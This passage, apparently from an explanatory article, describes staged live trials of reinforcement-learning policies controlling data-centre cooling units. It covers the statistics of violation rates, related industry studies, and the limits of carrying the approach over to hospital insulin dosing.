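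The researchers first tested policies on the log and inspected the actions they proposed without executing them. The operator then let the policy control four units in each room, and later six, while conventional controllers ran the rest. Finally, the policy controlled all ten or eleven. The system executed the average of the policy's last five outputs, which smooths sudden changes but delays the response by ten minutes on average.

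At one decision every five minutes, 2,000 hours contain 24,000 decisions. If these were independent, a record with no violations would put an upper limit on the violation rate of about 1 in 8,000 decisions. But successive temperatures are closely related, and treating each day as one trial gives about 83 trials and an upper limit of 3.6 per cent per day. There is less evidence for full control, because the reported runs with every unit lasted 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other.

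The operator would not have tolerated an unsafe baseline, so Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a smaller test system with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. CQL used little energy but controlled temperature poorly, even though it is designed to make pessimistic value estimates for untried actions. Their own method kept the temperature within the limit throughout six-hour runs at three server loads.

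*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from DeepMind, Google and Trane, reports live trials at two commercial sites with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. It lists evaluation, learning from offline data and keeping within constraints among the main difficulties. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training on sensor records supplemented with simulated conditions that had not yet occurred in its data centres. Meta chose a simulator because a policy learning on the live system might breach service requirements or let temperatures become unsafe.

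A hospital could copy the early stages of the data-centre trial by comparing a policy's proposed doses with the clinicians' decisions before anyone acts on the proposals. The later stages are harder to copy. In the server rooms, the six or seven units still under conventional control could help compensate if the policy ran the other four badly, but an insulin infusion has no such backup.
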